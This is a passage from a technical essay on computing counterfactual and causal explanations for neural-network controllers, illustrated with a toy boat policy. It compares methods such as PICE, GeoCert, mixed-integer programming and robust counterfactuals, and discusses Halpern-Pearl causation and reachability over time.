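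The experiments used networks with three layers of seven neurons and four data sets on credit and income, with up to 1,000 rejected cases from each. The table gives average distances and times for Adult (income) and Lending Club (loans). Gradient search, the standard approximate method, changes the input step by step in the direction that moves the output towards the desired class.

| Method | Adult: distance | Adult: seconds | Lending Club: distance | Lending Club: seconds |
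|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICE, all regions | 0.064 | 63.5 | 0.015 | 41.8 |
| PICE, regions containing data | 0.064 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.48 |
| PICE, sampled regions ("Fast") | 0.507 | 0.71 | 4.528 | 0.67 |
| Gradient search | 0.687 | 0.28 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

On the Adult dataset, the exact method found points more than ten times closer than gradient search did, but took over 200 times as long. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because these points can change a category by a fraction, which no real applicant can do. When Villani and colleagues rounded the categories and used a distance suited to them, the average distances on Adult were 6.76 for PICE and 7.01 for gradient search. This problem matters less for a controller, because a boat's speed and wave height vary continuously.

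The fast variant draws random points around the input and examines only the regions they fall in. On Lending Club it was about 50 times worse than gradient search. It can also miss a region entirely. In the boat example, if each variable of the random points has a standard deviation of 0.5 around (0.9, 0.9), fewer than one point in 1,000 falls anywhere in the region that contains the states where the boat stops, so a sample of 1,000 points would miss that region about four times in ten. Villani and colleagues give a lower bound on the chance of hitting every region, but they assume points spread evenly over a large box, whereas the algorithm draws them from a bell curve around the input.

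Searching only the regions that contain data took under a second and gave the same average distances as the full search, though the two are not guaranteed to match elsewhere. For a controller, the equivalent would be to search the regions the system visited in training or in service.

The algorithm as printed lists the regions again for every question. The regions don't depend on the question, so a controller's owner could list them once and store them. This is practical only for a controller with few inputs.

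### Searching outwards by distance

A search can also start at the actual state and explore regions only as needed. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) does this with an algorithm called GeoCert, which crosses facets as Vincent and Schwager's marching procedure does. GeoCert keeps a list of facets and pieces of the border between actions, and always takes the one nearest to the starting state. The search ends when the nearest one is a piece of the border.

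From (0.9, 0.9), the search proceeds as follows:

1. Region 000 has two facets to cross, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, both 0.1 away.
2. Crossing them opens regions 100 and 010. Each contains a piece of the border with SLOW at a distance of 1.10, and a facet 0.14 away that leads to region 110.
3. Region 110 contains a border piece 0.85 away.
4. That piece is now the nearest entry, so (1.5, 1.5) is the answer.

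The search never opens the three regions beyond x₁ + x₂ = 4. It can't miss a closer state, because any facets on the straight line to that state would be even closer, and the search would already have crossed them. If the target is a specific action, the search should stop only at a border piece where that action wins and continue through the others.

If the search stops early when the nearest entry in the list is 0.14 away, the boat is still guaranteed to keep its speed in every state closer than that. Jordan and colleagues also use the scores to improve this limit. At (0.9, 0.9) KEEP leads SLOW by 1, and moving the state by a distance d can raise SLOW's score by at most √2·d, so no SLOW state can be closer than 0.71. The program can calculate this limit before it opens any region.

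GeoCert and mixed-integer programming found the same exact straight-line distances on networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, with 784 inputs and 40 or 70 hidden neurons. GeoCert took 21.9 and 4.8 seconds on average, and mixed-integer programming took 5.8 and 4.0 seconds. On a network with 60 hidden neurons, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert guaranteed larger safe distances. This comparison was somewhat unfair because the mixed-integer program tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. In one case it could report only 2.0 where GeoCert reported 2.5.

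The amount of computation GeoCert needs depends on how many regions are closer to the current state than the nearest state that would change the action. GeoCert is therefore well suited to "why not?" questions about narrow decisions, where a nearby state would produce the target action. If the target action is far away or never occurs, GeoCert may have to search almost every region.

### One binary variable per neuron

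Mixed-integer programming leaves the regions implicit. The program describes the whole network with linear inequalities and gives each neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. For the boat's neuron h₁, with output y and bit δ, the inequalities are

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x₁ − 1

y ≤ 3δ

y ≤ x₁ − δ

If δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x₁ − 1, and the first requires this value to be at least 0. If δ is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second requires x₁ to be at most 1. The encoding is therefore exact. The 3 is the largest value of x₁ − 1 within the input limits.

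Two more inequalities require SLOW's score to be at least as high as the other two scores, and a solver minimises the distance. The solver fixes some bits and lets the rest take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the distance. If this bound is larger than the distance to a state the solver has already found, it can discard all the patterns with those fixed bit values at once.

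Mohammadi and colleagues speed this up by searching close to the actual state first. If neither of the boat's inputs may change by more than 1 from (0.9, 0.9), their sum is at most 3.8, so h₃ must be off and the solver doesn't need its bit. Two of their three variants start with a very small search distance, double it until they find a suitable state, and then narrow the distance down. On networks with two layers of ten neurons, their mixed-integer variants were faster than the gradient method DiCE and found closer points. DiCE also found no answer for two of 500 people in the Adult data.

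This approach guarantees the minimum to within a tolerance that the user chooses, so Villani and colleagues are too harsh when they write that it doesn't guarantee the minimum. *CONFEX* (2025) likewise describes mixed-integer programming as certain to return a valid and optimal answer if one exists. However, the guarantee depends on the solver's arithmetic. Mohammadi and colleagues report that in larger networks numerical errors caused some searches to fail and others to return points that were too far away. They recommend running two versions of the program to check the results.

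Network size is a more common obstacle. *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2024) tested the plain encoding on six-layer networks with a 60-second limit. With 50 neurons per layer (300 bits in total), the plain encoding found counterfactuals at an average distance of 1.90 on the Adult dataset, while the paper's own shortcut reached 0.36 in 0.66 seconds. With 100 or 200 neurons per layer, the plain encoding found no counterfactuals.

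The shortcut searches the regions of up to five nearby data points that have the desired class. Every bit is fixed within a region, so each search is a small problem. Tsiourvas and colleagues prove that the chance of missing the best region that contains such data falls exponentially with the number of regions searched. The nearest point overall may still be in a region without data.

No method can avoid these limits on every network. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), even an approximate answer can be hard to find. For some problems, any polynomial-time algorithm may return a point roughly ln n times as far away as the nearest one, where n measures the size of the problem.

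All these timings come from classifiers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games. A ship's controller might have far fewer inputs than a credit model and more neurons than the networks in *PICE*, so these timings don't show which method would be fastest for it.

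### Why the nearest state is fragile

The nearest counterfactual always lies on the border of the target action's region. If it were inside, a small step back towards the actual state would give a closer state that still produces the target action. At (1.5, 1.5) KEEP and SLOW both score 1, so whether the boat slows down there depends on its rule for ties. Programs can avoid the tie by requiring the target action to outscore the others by a small margin. Ignatiev and colleagues use 0.0001.

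Such a small lead doesn't protect against measurement errors. If the true closing speed is 1.45 when the waves are 1.5 metres high, the boat keeps its speed. A flat border through the centre of a small box cuts it in half, so about half of all small errors should undo the change of action. This matches the experiments in *PICE*, where 50.1% of random points close to the nearest counterfactuals still had the desired class on Adult and 51.7% did on HELOC, a data set about home loans. After the program moved each counterfactual further in the same direction, these figures rose to 98.8% and 98.5%.

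When there are more than two actions, moving further in the same direction can change the action again. The line from (0.9, 0.9) through (1.5, 1.5) enters SLOW but leaves it at (2.5, 2.5), where the policy switches to stopping the boat.

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, build the margin into the problem. They look for the nearest state that keeps the desired outcome under every error up to a size ρ:

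minimise dist(z, x) subject to π(z + s) = a′ for every error s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ

There are infinitely many possible errors, so the program starts with none and adds them as needed. Suppose each of the boat's inputs may be wrong by up to 0.1. The program first finds (1.5, 1.5), then searches for the error that lowers SLOW the most relative to KEEP. That error is −0.1 in both inputs, which puts SLOW 0.2 below KEEP. With this error added to the problem, the nearest state is (1.6, 1.6), where no error within the limit can undo the change of action. The margin increases the distance from 0.85 to 0.99.

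Maragno and colleagues prove that this process ends for ReLU networks, up to a small tolerance. However, each added error needs another copy of the network's inequalities and bits, so problems with many rounds require a lot of computation.

A wider margin can change the explanation as well as the distance. For errors of up to 0.5, the nearest safe state is (2, 2). Above 0.5, no state reached by raising both inputs equally is safe, because the SLOW region between KEEP and STOP is too narrow there. For errors of 0.6, the nearest safe state is (2.6, 0.9), which changes only the closing speed.

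### Realistic states and permitted changes

A nearby state may never occur. Tsiourvas and colleagues use the local outlier factor to exclude such points. It compares how densely the data surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. In a test on only 20 people from the Adult dataset, with 50 neurons per layer, this constraint reduced the number of outliers from seven to four and raised the average distance from 0.36 to 0.44. The four outliers probably remained because the constraint compared each point with a single neighbour, while the test for outliers used the software's default settings.

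A controller's designers could use logged states as the data, but this would also exclude rare emergencies, which may be the states an investigator most wants to ask about.

The person asking may also want to hold some variables fixed. For example, a crew can change the boat's closing speed but not the waves. With x₂ held at 0.9, the nearest SLOW state is (2, 0.9), whichever measure from the table the program uses. STOP would require a closing speed above 4.1, which is outside the limits, so the boat never stops in waves of 0.9 metres. All three exact methods can include such limits as extra linear inequalities. They don't check whether one variable can really change while another stays the same, which is a causal question.

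Limiting the number of changed features is harder when the features aren't specified in advance. On Lending Club, the nearest points in *PICE* changed 64 input features on average. A variant that first chose a few important features reduced this to three, but the distance rose from 0.015 to 2.13 and the search failed in 13% of cases. COGS, a heuristic method, changed 3.4 features, with a distance of 0.39 and no failures. The *PICE* variant is exact for the features it is given, but a poor choice of features can cancel that advantage.

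### Guaranteeing more than one state

The owner can't tell from a single counterfactual state what the policy would do in nearby states. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore look for a counterfactual explanation that covers a set of states. The explanation gives some state variables new values, keeps others at their actual values, and lets the rest take any value. The policy is guaranteed to take the new action in every state that fits this description.

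Suppose the boat is in a bay where the waves never exceed 1.5 metres. At (0.9, 0.9), one such explanation is "if the closing speed were 3, the boat would slow down whatever the wave height". Without that limit on the waves, the boat would stop at a closing speed of 3 in waves above two metres, so the explanation would have to fix the wave height at 0.9 to guarantee SLOW. It could still apply to any wave height if it guaranteed only that the boat would not keep its speed.

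Ignatiev and colleagues build these explanations from two ideas they also use elsewhere, contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons:

1. Find a contrastive explanation and a state where its variables change the action.
2. Find a sufficient reason for the action in that new state, keeping all the changed variables in it.
3. Hold the other variables in the sufficient reason at their actual values, and leave the rest free.

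They prove that the second step always works. If a sufficient reason for the new action left out one of the changed variables, that variable could go back to its old value without affecting the new action. A smaller set of changes would then have been enough, but a contrastive explanation is by definition a minimal set of changes.

The method needs no measure of distance, so the choice between metres and feet doesn't affect its answer. It also never returns (1.5, 1.5), because changing one variable is enough. The order in which it tests the variables still affects the answer. If it first tests whether the closing speed can stay fixed, it can, because changing the waves alone changes the action, and the explanation is then based on the waves. An owner who prefers an explanation based on the closing speed can have the program test the waves first.

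The tests covered 3,755 predictions on 21 data sets. The ReLU networks had hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, between 7 and 60 inputs, and 273 to 1,121 weights and constants. Every run finished. On a laptop, an explanation took 0.31 seconds on average, with a median of 0.08 and a maximum of 27.7. Half of the explanations changed only one variable.

The guaranteed sets were often small. On average, 17.4% of the variables were free, and 21.8% of the explanations covered a single point. These figures improved to 22.2% and 11.8% when the program chose a new state in which the new class led by as much as possible, since a state near the border usually requires fixing more variables. For models made of decision trees, 58.3% of the variables were free, so the small sets are partly due to the networks.

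For a controller with continuous inputs, even these figures are too favorable. The boat's explanation requires a closing speed of exactly 3, so it covers only a line on the chart of states, which has no area. Replacing the exact values with ranges, as Rocha Filho and colleagues do for sufficient reasons, would help. For example, in the bay, the boat slows down at any closing speed between 2 and 3.5, whatever the waves.

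## In what sense the explanations are causal

If the owner is told that the boat kept its speed because the waves were low, this could mean that a low wave reading made KEEP score highest, that the state of the sea made the boat carry on, or that the boat carried on in order to arrive sooner. The first is a claim about the network, the second about the world, and the third about purpose. Woods and colleagues call their explanations causal without separating these meanings.

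The geometry of the regions supports only the claim about the network. Two boats could have the same controller but respond differently to waves. Waves from behind push the first boat along, so its closing speed rises with the wave height, while the second is too heavy for the waves to matter. The weights, the regions and the York answers are identical, yet rising waves would change the first boat's action sooner. The weights contain no information about this difference or about the controller's purpose. One engineer might have trained the network to save fuel, another to protect the hull, and a third might have typed in round numbers for the weights, as in the boat example. If all three ended up with the same weights, their boats would get the same explanations.

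### The case for calling them causal

The argument for calling the explanations causal is that the network is a deterministic mechanism that turns readings into an action, that an engineer can set the readings to any values, and that the answers show the owner what the controller would have done if the readings had been different. At (0.9, 0.9), for instance, it would have chosen SLOW if only the wave reading had been changed, to 2.5.

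Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make a similar argument about algorithms in general. They distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two normally match, but an experimenter can change the inputs without changing the object. In this sense the inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer.

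The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder of three levels. Questions at the lowest level are about whether A and B are associated, those at the middle level are about whether changing A changes B, and those at the top are about whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the ladder to criticise research on language models for often supporting higher-level claims with lower-level evidence.

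The top level is usually the hardest to reach because nobody can replay the past with one thing changed. With a deterministic network, an engineer can do this by changing one reading and keeping the weights and the other readings the same. Each replay answers one "what if" question. A York answer resolves all such questions inside its region at once, while most causal claims about neural networks cover less.

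### Objections to the three premises

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) treats causal equations as assignments, which gives them a direction. If the equation for X is X = U + Y, changing Y changes X, but it doesn't follow that changing X changes Y. The physical controller has the same asymmetry. Overwriting the wave reading in its memory changes the action, but overwriting the action does not change the wave reading. This is a reply to the objection that a function is not a mechanism because an equation between numbers has no direction.

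The critic's objection is stronger when it comes to the neurons. Woods and colleagues suggest that their inequalities help explain the "decision making processes of earlier layers". Suppose an engineer gave the boat a fourth neuron, max(0, x₁ − 0.5), and added its output to all three scores. The scores would keep the same ranking, so every action would stay the same, but the answer at (0.9, 0.9) would now also require a closing speed above 0.5. Joshi and colleagues call hypotheses that we cannot distinguish with the available evidence an "equivalence class", and we cannot distinguish these two networks by the boat's behaviour. The extra inequality reflects how the controller was built and has no bearing on what it does. The causal claim is therefore safer if it covers only the readings and the action.

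The second premise, that an engineer can set each reading separately, is true, but the resulting combinations may never occur at sea. For example, if speed and waves rise together, two-metre waves may never occur at 0.9 metres per second. Janzing and colleagues show that an analyst who leaves out such combinations can give credit to an input that the function ignores. In their example, a function has two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. It returns the first and ignores the second. The analyst divides the credit for an output of 1 using Shapley values, which average what each input adds over all the orders in which the analyst could take the inputs into account. The ignored input gets half the credit if the analyst considers only combinations that occur, but none if the analyst varies the inputs separately.

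*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two approaches on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Changing the features picked by the method that varies features separately lowered the predicted risk far more than changing those picked by the method that respects correlations. This supports the claim about the model but doesn't show that the borrowers would default less often.

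The third premise is only partly true. A York why answer gives conditions that guarantee an action, but it doesn't show that each condition made a difference. For example, the lower limit on the closing speed at (1.5, 0.5) made no difference. The why-not answers, once repaired, are closer to what the premise requires, because they describe states in which the action would change.

### When the waves push the boat

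A causal claim about the world needs a description of how things in it affect each other, such as a structural causal model. This kind of model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, and everything that depends on that variable changes accordingly. Halpern considers only models without loops, in which no variable can affect itself through others.

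For the boat with waves from behind, the model could be:

waves = w

speed = u + 0.5 · waves

wave reading = waves

speed reading = speed

action = π(speed reading, wave reading)

Here w depends on the weather, u is the closing speed the boat would have in flat water, and each metre of wave height adds half a metre per second.

To find out what higher waves would have done at (0.9, 0.9), we first infer the background value from what actually happened, which gives u = 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. We then set the waves to a new height and recompute the rest. At 1.7 metres the speed is 1.3, the two readings add up to 3, and SLOW ties with KEEP. Above that height the boat slows down, and above about 3.03 metres it stops.

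Overwriting the wave reading alone is a different intervention in the same model. The speed reading stays at 0.9, so the boat slows down only when the wave reading is above 2. It never stops, because that would take a reading above 4.1, which is outside the limits. The region geometry gives this answer because it treats the inputs as separate. The answer is correct for the network but does not predict the boat's behaviour at sea, where it slows down in 1.8-metre waves.

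### Which facts count as causes

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. This "but-for" test fails when there is a backup cause. In an example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, yet her throw was clearly the cause.

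Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles such cases by holding some facts as they were. In Halpern's modified version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value x′ and a set W of other variables such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
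3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can be one variable or several. If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. In the bottle example, W contains the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. With that held fixed, the bottle would have stayed intact if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause. Without a separate variable for whether Billy's rock hits, Suzy's and Billy's throws would be indistinguishable in the model, so the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes.

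The second condition matters for the boat when waves come from ahead and hold it back. Suppose its closing speed is 3.2 minus the wave height. In waves of 1.6 metres the speed is also 1.6, and the controller chooses SLOW. The boat would go faster in calmer water, but the controller chooses SLOW at every wave height, so the waves fail the but-for test. If the speed had stayed at 1.6 with waves of only 1.2 metres, however, SLOW would have scored 0.8 and the boat would have kept its speed. The wave height was therefore an actual cause of the decision to slow down.

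The third condition removes unnecessary variables, but a cause sometimes needs more than one. At (2.2, 2.2), if neither variable affects the other, the speed and the waves are each high enough to rule out KEEP. Changing only one of them can't restore KEEP, so the two are a cause together but not separately.

Region geometry holds all the other inputs at their actual values, which is one possible choice of W. If changing one input then changes the action, the corresponding fact is an actual cause, provided the readings are accurate and the model treats the inputs as separate variables. Neither assumption comes from the weights. Even if both hold, the geometry can miss causes that work through another input. Suppose the waves come from behind and never exceed 1.8 metres. With the speed held at 0.9, no possible wave height changes the action. But waves of 1.8 metres would raise the speed to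 1.35 and make the boat slow down, so the low waves were an actual cause of the boat keeping its speed.

### Computing the causes for a neural network

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) finds every actual cause of a ReLU network's output when a structural causal model links its inputs. All the inputs are true-or-false variables, and someone has to supply the causal model.

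The program goes through sets of variables, smallest first, and reverses the values in each set. Every other variable then either follows its equation or keeps its actual value, which gives a huge number of combinations. Instead of testing each one, the program leaves most of these choices open and calculates a range that must contain the network's output. If the whole range is on one side of the decision threshold, all the remaining combinations give the same decision. Otherwise the program fixes one more choice and recalculates the range. It skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, so all the causes it returns are minimal.

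On randomly generated models, every run with up to 28 variables finished within the three-minute limit, and the median time at 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. Testing all combinations directly worked only up to 20 variables. Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. Giving only one cause as the explanation would therefore often leave out other, equally valid causes.

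Strobel and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring the links between inputs. Their case study was a network that selects households in a US food-assistance programme for review. Ten of its 20 inputs follow from the other ten by the programme's rules. Across 11 household profiles, ignoring these rules raised the median number of reported causes from 23 to 50. They classed 14.9% of the causes found this way as spurious, because the network's decision no longer changed once the dependent inputs followed their rules. On the random models, 5.0% were spurious and another 74.3% worked but were larger than necessary.

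"Spurious" is too strong. The test lets every dependent input change, but Halpern's definition allows any of them to keep their actual values. If they all do, the network receives the same inputs as before and its decision changes, so each of these sets meets the second condition and at worst contains a smaller cause. In the paper's loan applicant example, reversing "high expenses" and "unsecured exposure" together changes the applicant's rating if the cash flow stays as it was, but not if the cash flow is allowed to turn negative as a result. The paper correctly lists the pair as an actual cause. The 14.9% is better understood as the share of reported causes that would fail if someone acted on them and let the consequences follow, which is still a good reason to model the links.

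### What a continuous controller would need

Strobel and colleagues say that continuous variables would require specifying which interventions are allowed and what "minimal" means. Halpern's definition allows a variable to be changed to any other value. In the boat example, if waves of four metres are allowed, the wave height is therefore a cause of keeping speed at (0.9, 0.9), whether the boat would slow down at 1.7 metres or at 2. A useful answer would have to include the threshold or limit how far the variable may move.

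The region method could do part of this work. If the equations linking the inputs are linear, an engineer can substitute them into the network's first layer, which gives another ReLU network whose inputs are the flat-water speed u and the wave height. The York answer at (0.9, 0.9) then becomes u + 0.5 · waves ≤ 1 and waves ≤ 1, which correctly covers changes in the sea. Piecewise linear equations would need extra ReLU layers in front of the network, and the added neurons would usually create more regions to search.

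The answer would then be only as accurate as the equations. If a metre of wave height actually adds 0.4 metres per second rather than 0.5, the boat slows down at about 1.76 metres instead of 1.7, and examining the network would not reveal the error. The boat's action also affects its later speed, so a model without loops needs separate variables for each moment.

### Explaining an action by its effects

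The York paper takes its "why" and "why not" questions from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019). The earlier paper answers them differently, by explaining an action in terms of what it leads to.

The action-influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action. The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions. People draw the graph by hand. In it, for instance, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots when the action is "build supply depot". The program learns the equations by regression during training, using the states recorded before and after each action. Each record updates only the equations for the action taken.

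To answer a why question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the action's immediate effect and the variables just before the reward, which represent the agent's goals, and leaves out the steps in between. Madumal and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation, a term unrelated to redundant inequalities. For a why-not question, the program also simulates the chain for the other action and reports where the two differ. For example, when asked why the agent didn't build barracks, the program answers that supply depots were more desirable because the agent's goal was to destroy more units and buildings. The agent had one depot, and the best number according to the model was three.

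The user study recruited 120 people online and divided them equally among four groups. They watched clips of the agent playing, and three of the groups could ask for explanations. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They earned two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
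| Causal explanation with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Explanation naming relevant variables | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

Participants given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given explanations that named relevant variables (p = 0.034). Participants given the detailed version did not score significantly higher than either group. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little. Participants also rated the simpler causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the ones naming relevant variables, but there was no significant effect on trust.

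These results don't carry over to the York method. An action-influence answer describes what actions do in the game and assumes that the agent acts to get the reward, without examining the policy itself. If an agent built a depot because of a quirk in its network, it would get the same explanation as one that had learned a sound strategy. The York answers describe the policy exactly but don't include the consequences of actions. For the boat, an answer like those in the study might be "to arrive sooner", which analysing the regions could not produce.

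Madumal and colleagues tested the earlier approach with six learning algorithms, including Deep Q-Networks, although Woods and colleagues also write that it was limited to simpler ones such as Q-learning. The approach's real restrictions were the hand-drawn graph and the small set of discrete actions. On a walking robot with continuous actions, the model predicted only about 57% of the agent's actions, compared with up to 94.7% in StarCraft II.

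### Newer causal models of agents

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) builds the graph from recorded episodes instead of having people draw it, though people still have to choose the variables. The program estimates how changing one variable affects the next change in another, with the remaining variables held fixed, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. The arrows are causal only if the recorded variables include every relevant common cause, which the paper assumes.

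The graphs predicted 86.0% of an agent's actions in a small strategy game, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. On the simpler task of balancing a pole, the tree was better, at 94.1% against 91.4%. The test covered only cases in which the graph contained a cause for the action. Eight experienced players also predicted what would happen next in a game. They got eight out of eight right with the graphs and four out of eight without them. This is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to be conclusive. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour and don't recover the network's own computations.

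Another approach is to intervene while the agent is running. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add random changes to a policy's actions and record the effect on the total reward. They use these results to learn a simpler causal model that responds to such changes roughly as the full system does. In tests that included a robot playing table tennis, their method revealed biases and failures of the trained policies. Unlike the York method, which explains why a policy chose an action, this method explains why the policy succeeds or fails.

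*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learning a model of the environment alongside the policy, then measuring how strongly each part of the current state affects the next state. Its explanations varied 82% less between similar states than random explanations did, but random explanations are a very weak baseline. The measure describes how the environment responds, so a variable could rank highly even if the policy did not use it.

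### Acting for a purpose

People also seem to want explanations of a machine's behavior to cite a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 54 people explained what vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios, and 382 others rated the explanations. The raters scored explanations that cited a purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, which described how the scenario would have to change for the car to act differently, much as the York why-not answers do. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to cite a purpose. But the ratings measure which explanations people like, and a purpose can sound convincing without being true.

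*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for such claims. Roughly, an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so getting the money was his purpose. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was a side effect.

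An engineer couldn't find out whether the boat slows down to protect its hull by guaranteeing that keeping speed would do no damage and seeing whether it still slowed down. The finished controller receives only the closing speed and the wave height, so the guarantee wouldn't change how it responds to them. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's purpose can be inferred from its behaviour if it adapts optimally to such changes and adapts only to gain by them. The finished controller doesn't adapt, so the proof doesn't cover it. The engineer could instead retrain the controller with the guarantee in place, and the result would give some evidence of what the controller was trained to achieve. But nobody trained the weights in this example, so the only purpose to find is that of the person who wrote them.

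## From a single decision to behaviour over time

Suppose the boat is approaching a moored barge 60 metres ahead at 0.9 metres per second, in waves of 0.9 metres. Every second it keeps its speed, and the York answer to "why?" is always that the closing speed is at most 1 and the wave height is at most 1. The answer is true each time, but the boat hits the barge after 67 seconds. Distance isn't one of the controller's inputs, so the answer doesn't change as the barge gets closer.

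A controller's action helps determine the next state, whereas a classifier's label for one image doesn't affect which image comes next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can resist small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe later, because errors add up. The York algorithms analyse one state at a time and use no information about how one state leads to the next.

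### Which states the boat can reach

A counterfactual state may also be one that the boat can't get to, or can't get to soon. Assume that while the boat keeps its speed, the closing speed can rise by at most 0.3 metres per second each second, for instance because a vessel ahead is braking. The waves can grow by at most 0.1 metres each second. Starting from (0.9, 0.9), after t seconds

x₁ ≤ 0.9 + 0.3t

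x₂ ≤ 0.9 + 0.1t

so x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.8 + 0.4t. This reaches 3 after three seconds, at (1.8, 1.2), where SLOW ties with KEEP. Neither input can reach 2 by then, so no SLOW state is possible earlier.

| State on the border of SLOW | Straight-line distance from (0.9, 0.9) | Earliest arrival |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.85 | 6 s |
| (1.8, 1.2) | 0.95 | 3 s |
| (2, 0.9) | 1.10 | 3.7 s |
| (0.9, 2) | 1.10 | 11 s |

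The state nearest in a straight line takes twice as long to reach as the earliest one, because the waves have to grow by 0.6 metres. Counting boundary crossings doesn't find the earliest state either. The repaired York search gives two answers, and the one about the waves describes states at least 11 seconds away.

Finding the earliest state is no harder than finding the nearest. In each region, a linear program minimises t subject to the two limits above and the conditions for SLOW. The exact searches for the nearest counterfactual then work with time as the measure of distance. This relies on the limits staying the same until the boat first slows down, which they do here because the boat's speed is constant up to that point.

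The same limits show how long an explanation remains valid. The York answer at (0.9, 0.9) can stop being valid after a third of a second, when the closing speed passes 1, although the action can't change for three seconds.

An accident investigator would look backwards instead. If the boat was at (0.6, 0.8) three seconds ago, it could have reached (1.5, 1.1) at most by now, and it would still keep its speed there. So nothing that could have happened in those three seconds would have made it slow down by now, and the investigator has to look further back.

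*RACCER* (2023) introduced the search for reachable counterfactuals into reinforcement learning. It searches the states reached by taking actions from the current one, and gives priority to counterfactuals that are few actions away, that the policy is likely to reach, and that chance events are unlikely to prevent. In a user study, its explanations helped people predict an agent's behaviour better than those of GANterfactual-RL, which generates realistic-looking states from recorded data.

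*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* describes two later variants. One looks ahead from the present state, and the other goes back several steps and replays the past with different actions. The paper tests them on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 38 state variables, where the policy decides how many bikes to move and where. All the methods found a counterfactual for 99 of 100 states.

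The reachable states never broke the system's rules, while 18% of GANterfactual-RL's did, for example by having more bikes at a station than it can hold. The reachable states were almost certain to follow the rules because the simulator produced them. They took 35 to 191 seconds each to generate on average, while GANterfactual-RL needed under a millisecond per state after about 50,000 seconds of training.

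These searches are heuristic, so they can miss a state where the policy would act differently. The linear programs used for the boat can prove that no such state is reachable within three seconds, but they need limits on how fast the state can change, whereas the searches need only a simulator.

### Explaining several decisions at once

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extend sufficient reasons from one decision to a run of k decisions. Let x₁, …, x_k now stand for the states in the run and a₁, …, a_k for the actions. An explanation is a list of sets E₁, …, E_k, one set of state variables for each step, such that

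π(z₁) = a₁, …, π(z_k) = a_k for every possible sequence z₁, …, z_k in which each zᵢ agrees with xᵢ on the variables in Eᵢ.

A sequence of states is possible if each state can follow the one before it, given the action the policy takes in the earlier state. These rules are called transition constraints, and they can make the explanation short.

Suppose the boat stays at (0.9, 0.9) for three decisions, one second apart. Explaining each decision separately takes six readings, because each needs both the closing speed and the wave height. But given the first two readings, the closing speed two seconds later is at most 1.5 and the waves are at most 1.1 metres, so the boat must still keep its speed. The first two readings therefore explain all three decisions. A fourth decision would need one more reading, because by then the boat could be at (1.8, 1.2).

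This explanation would be more useful with inequalities than with fixed values. The conditions for KEEP are all upper limits, so lowering each limit by the most its left side can rise in two seconds is enough to cover the next two decisions. If the closing speed is below 1.4, the wave height is below 1.8 and their sum is below 2.2, the boat will keep its speed now and at the next two decisions. These conditions hold in 58% of the area where the boat keeps its speed now.

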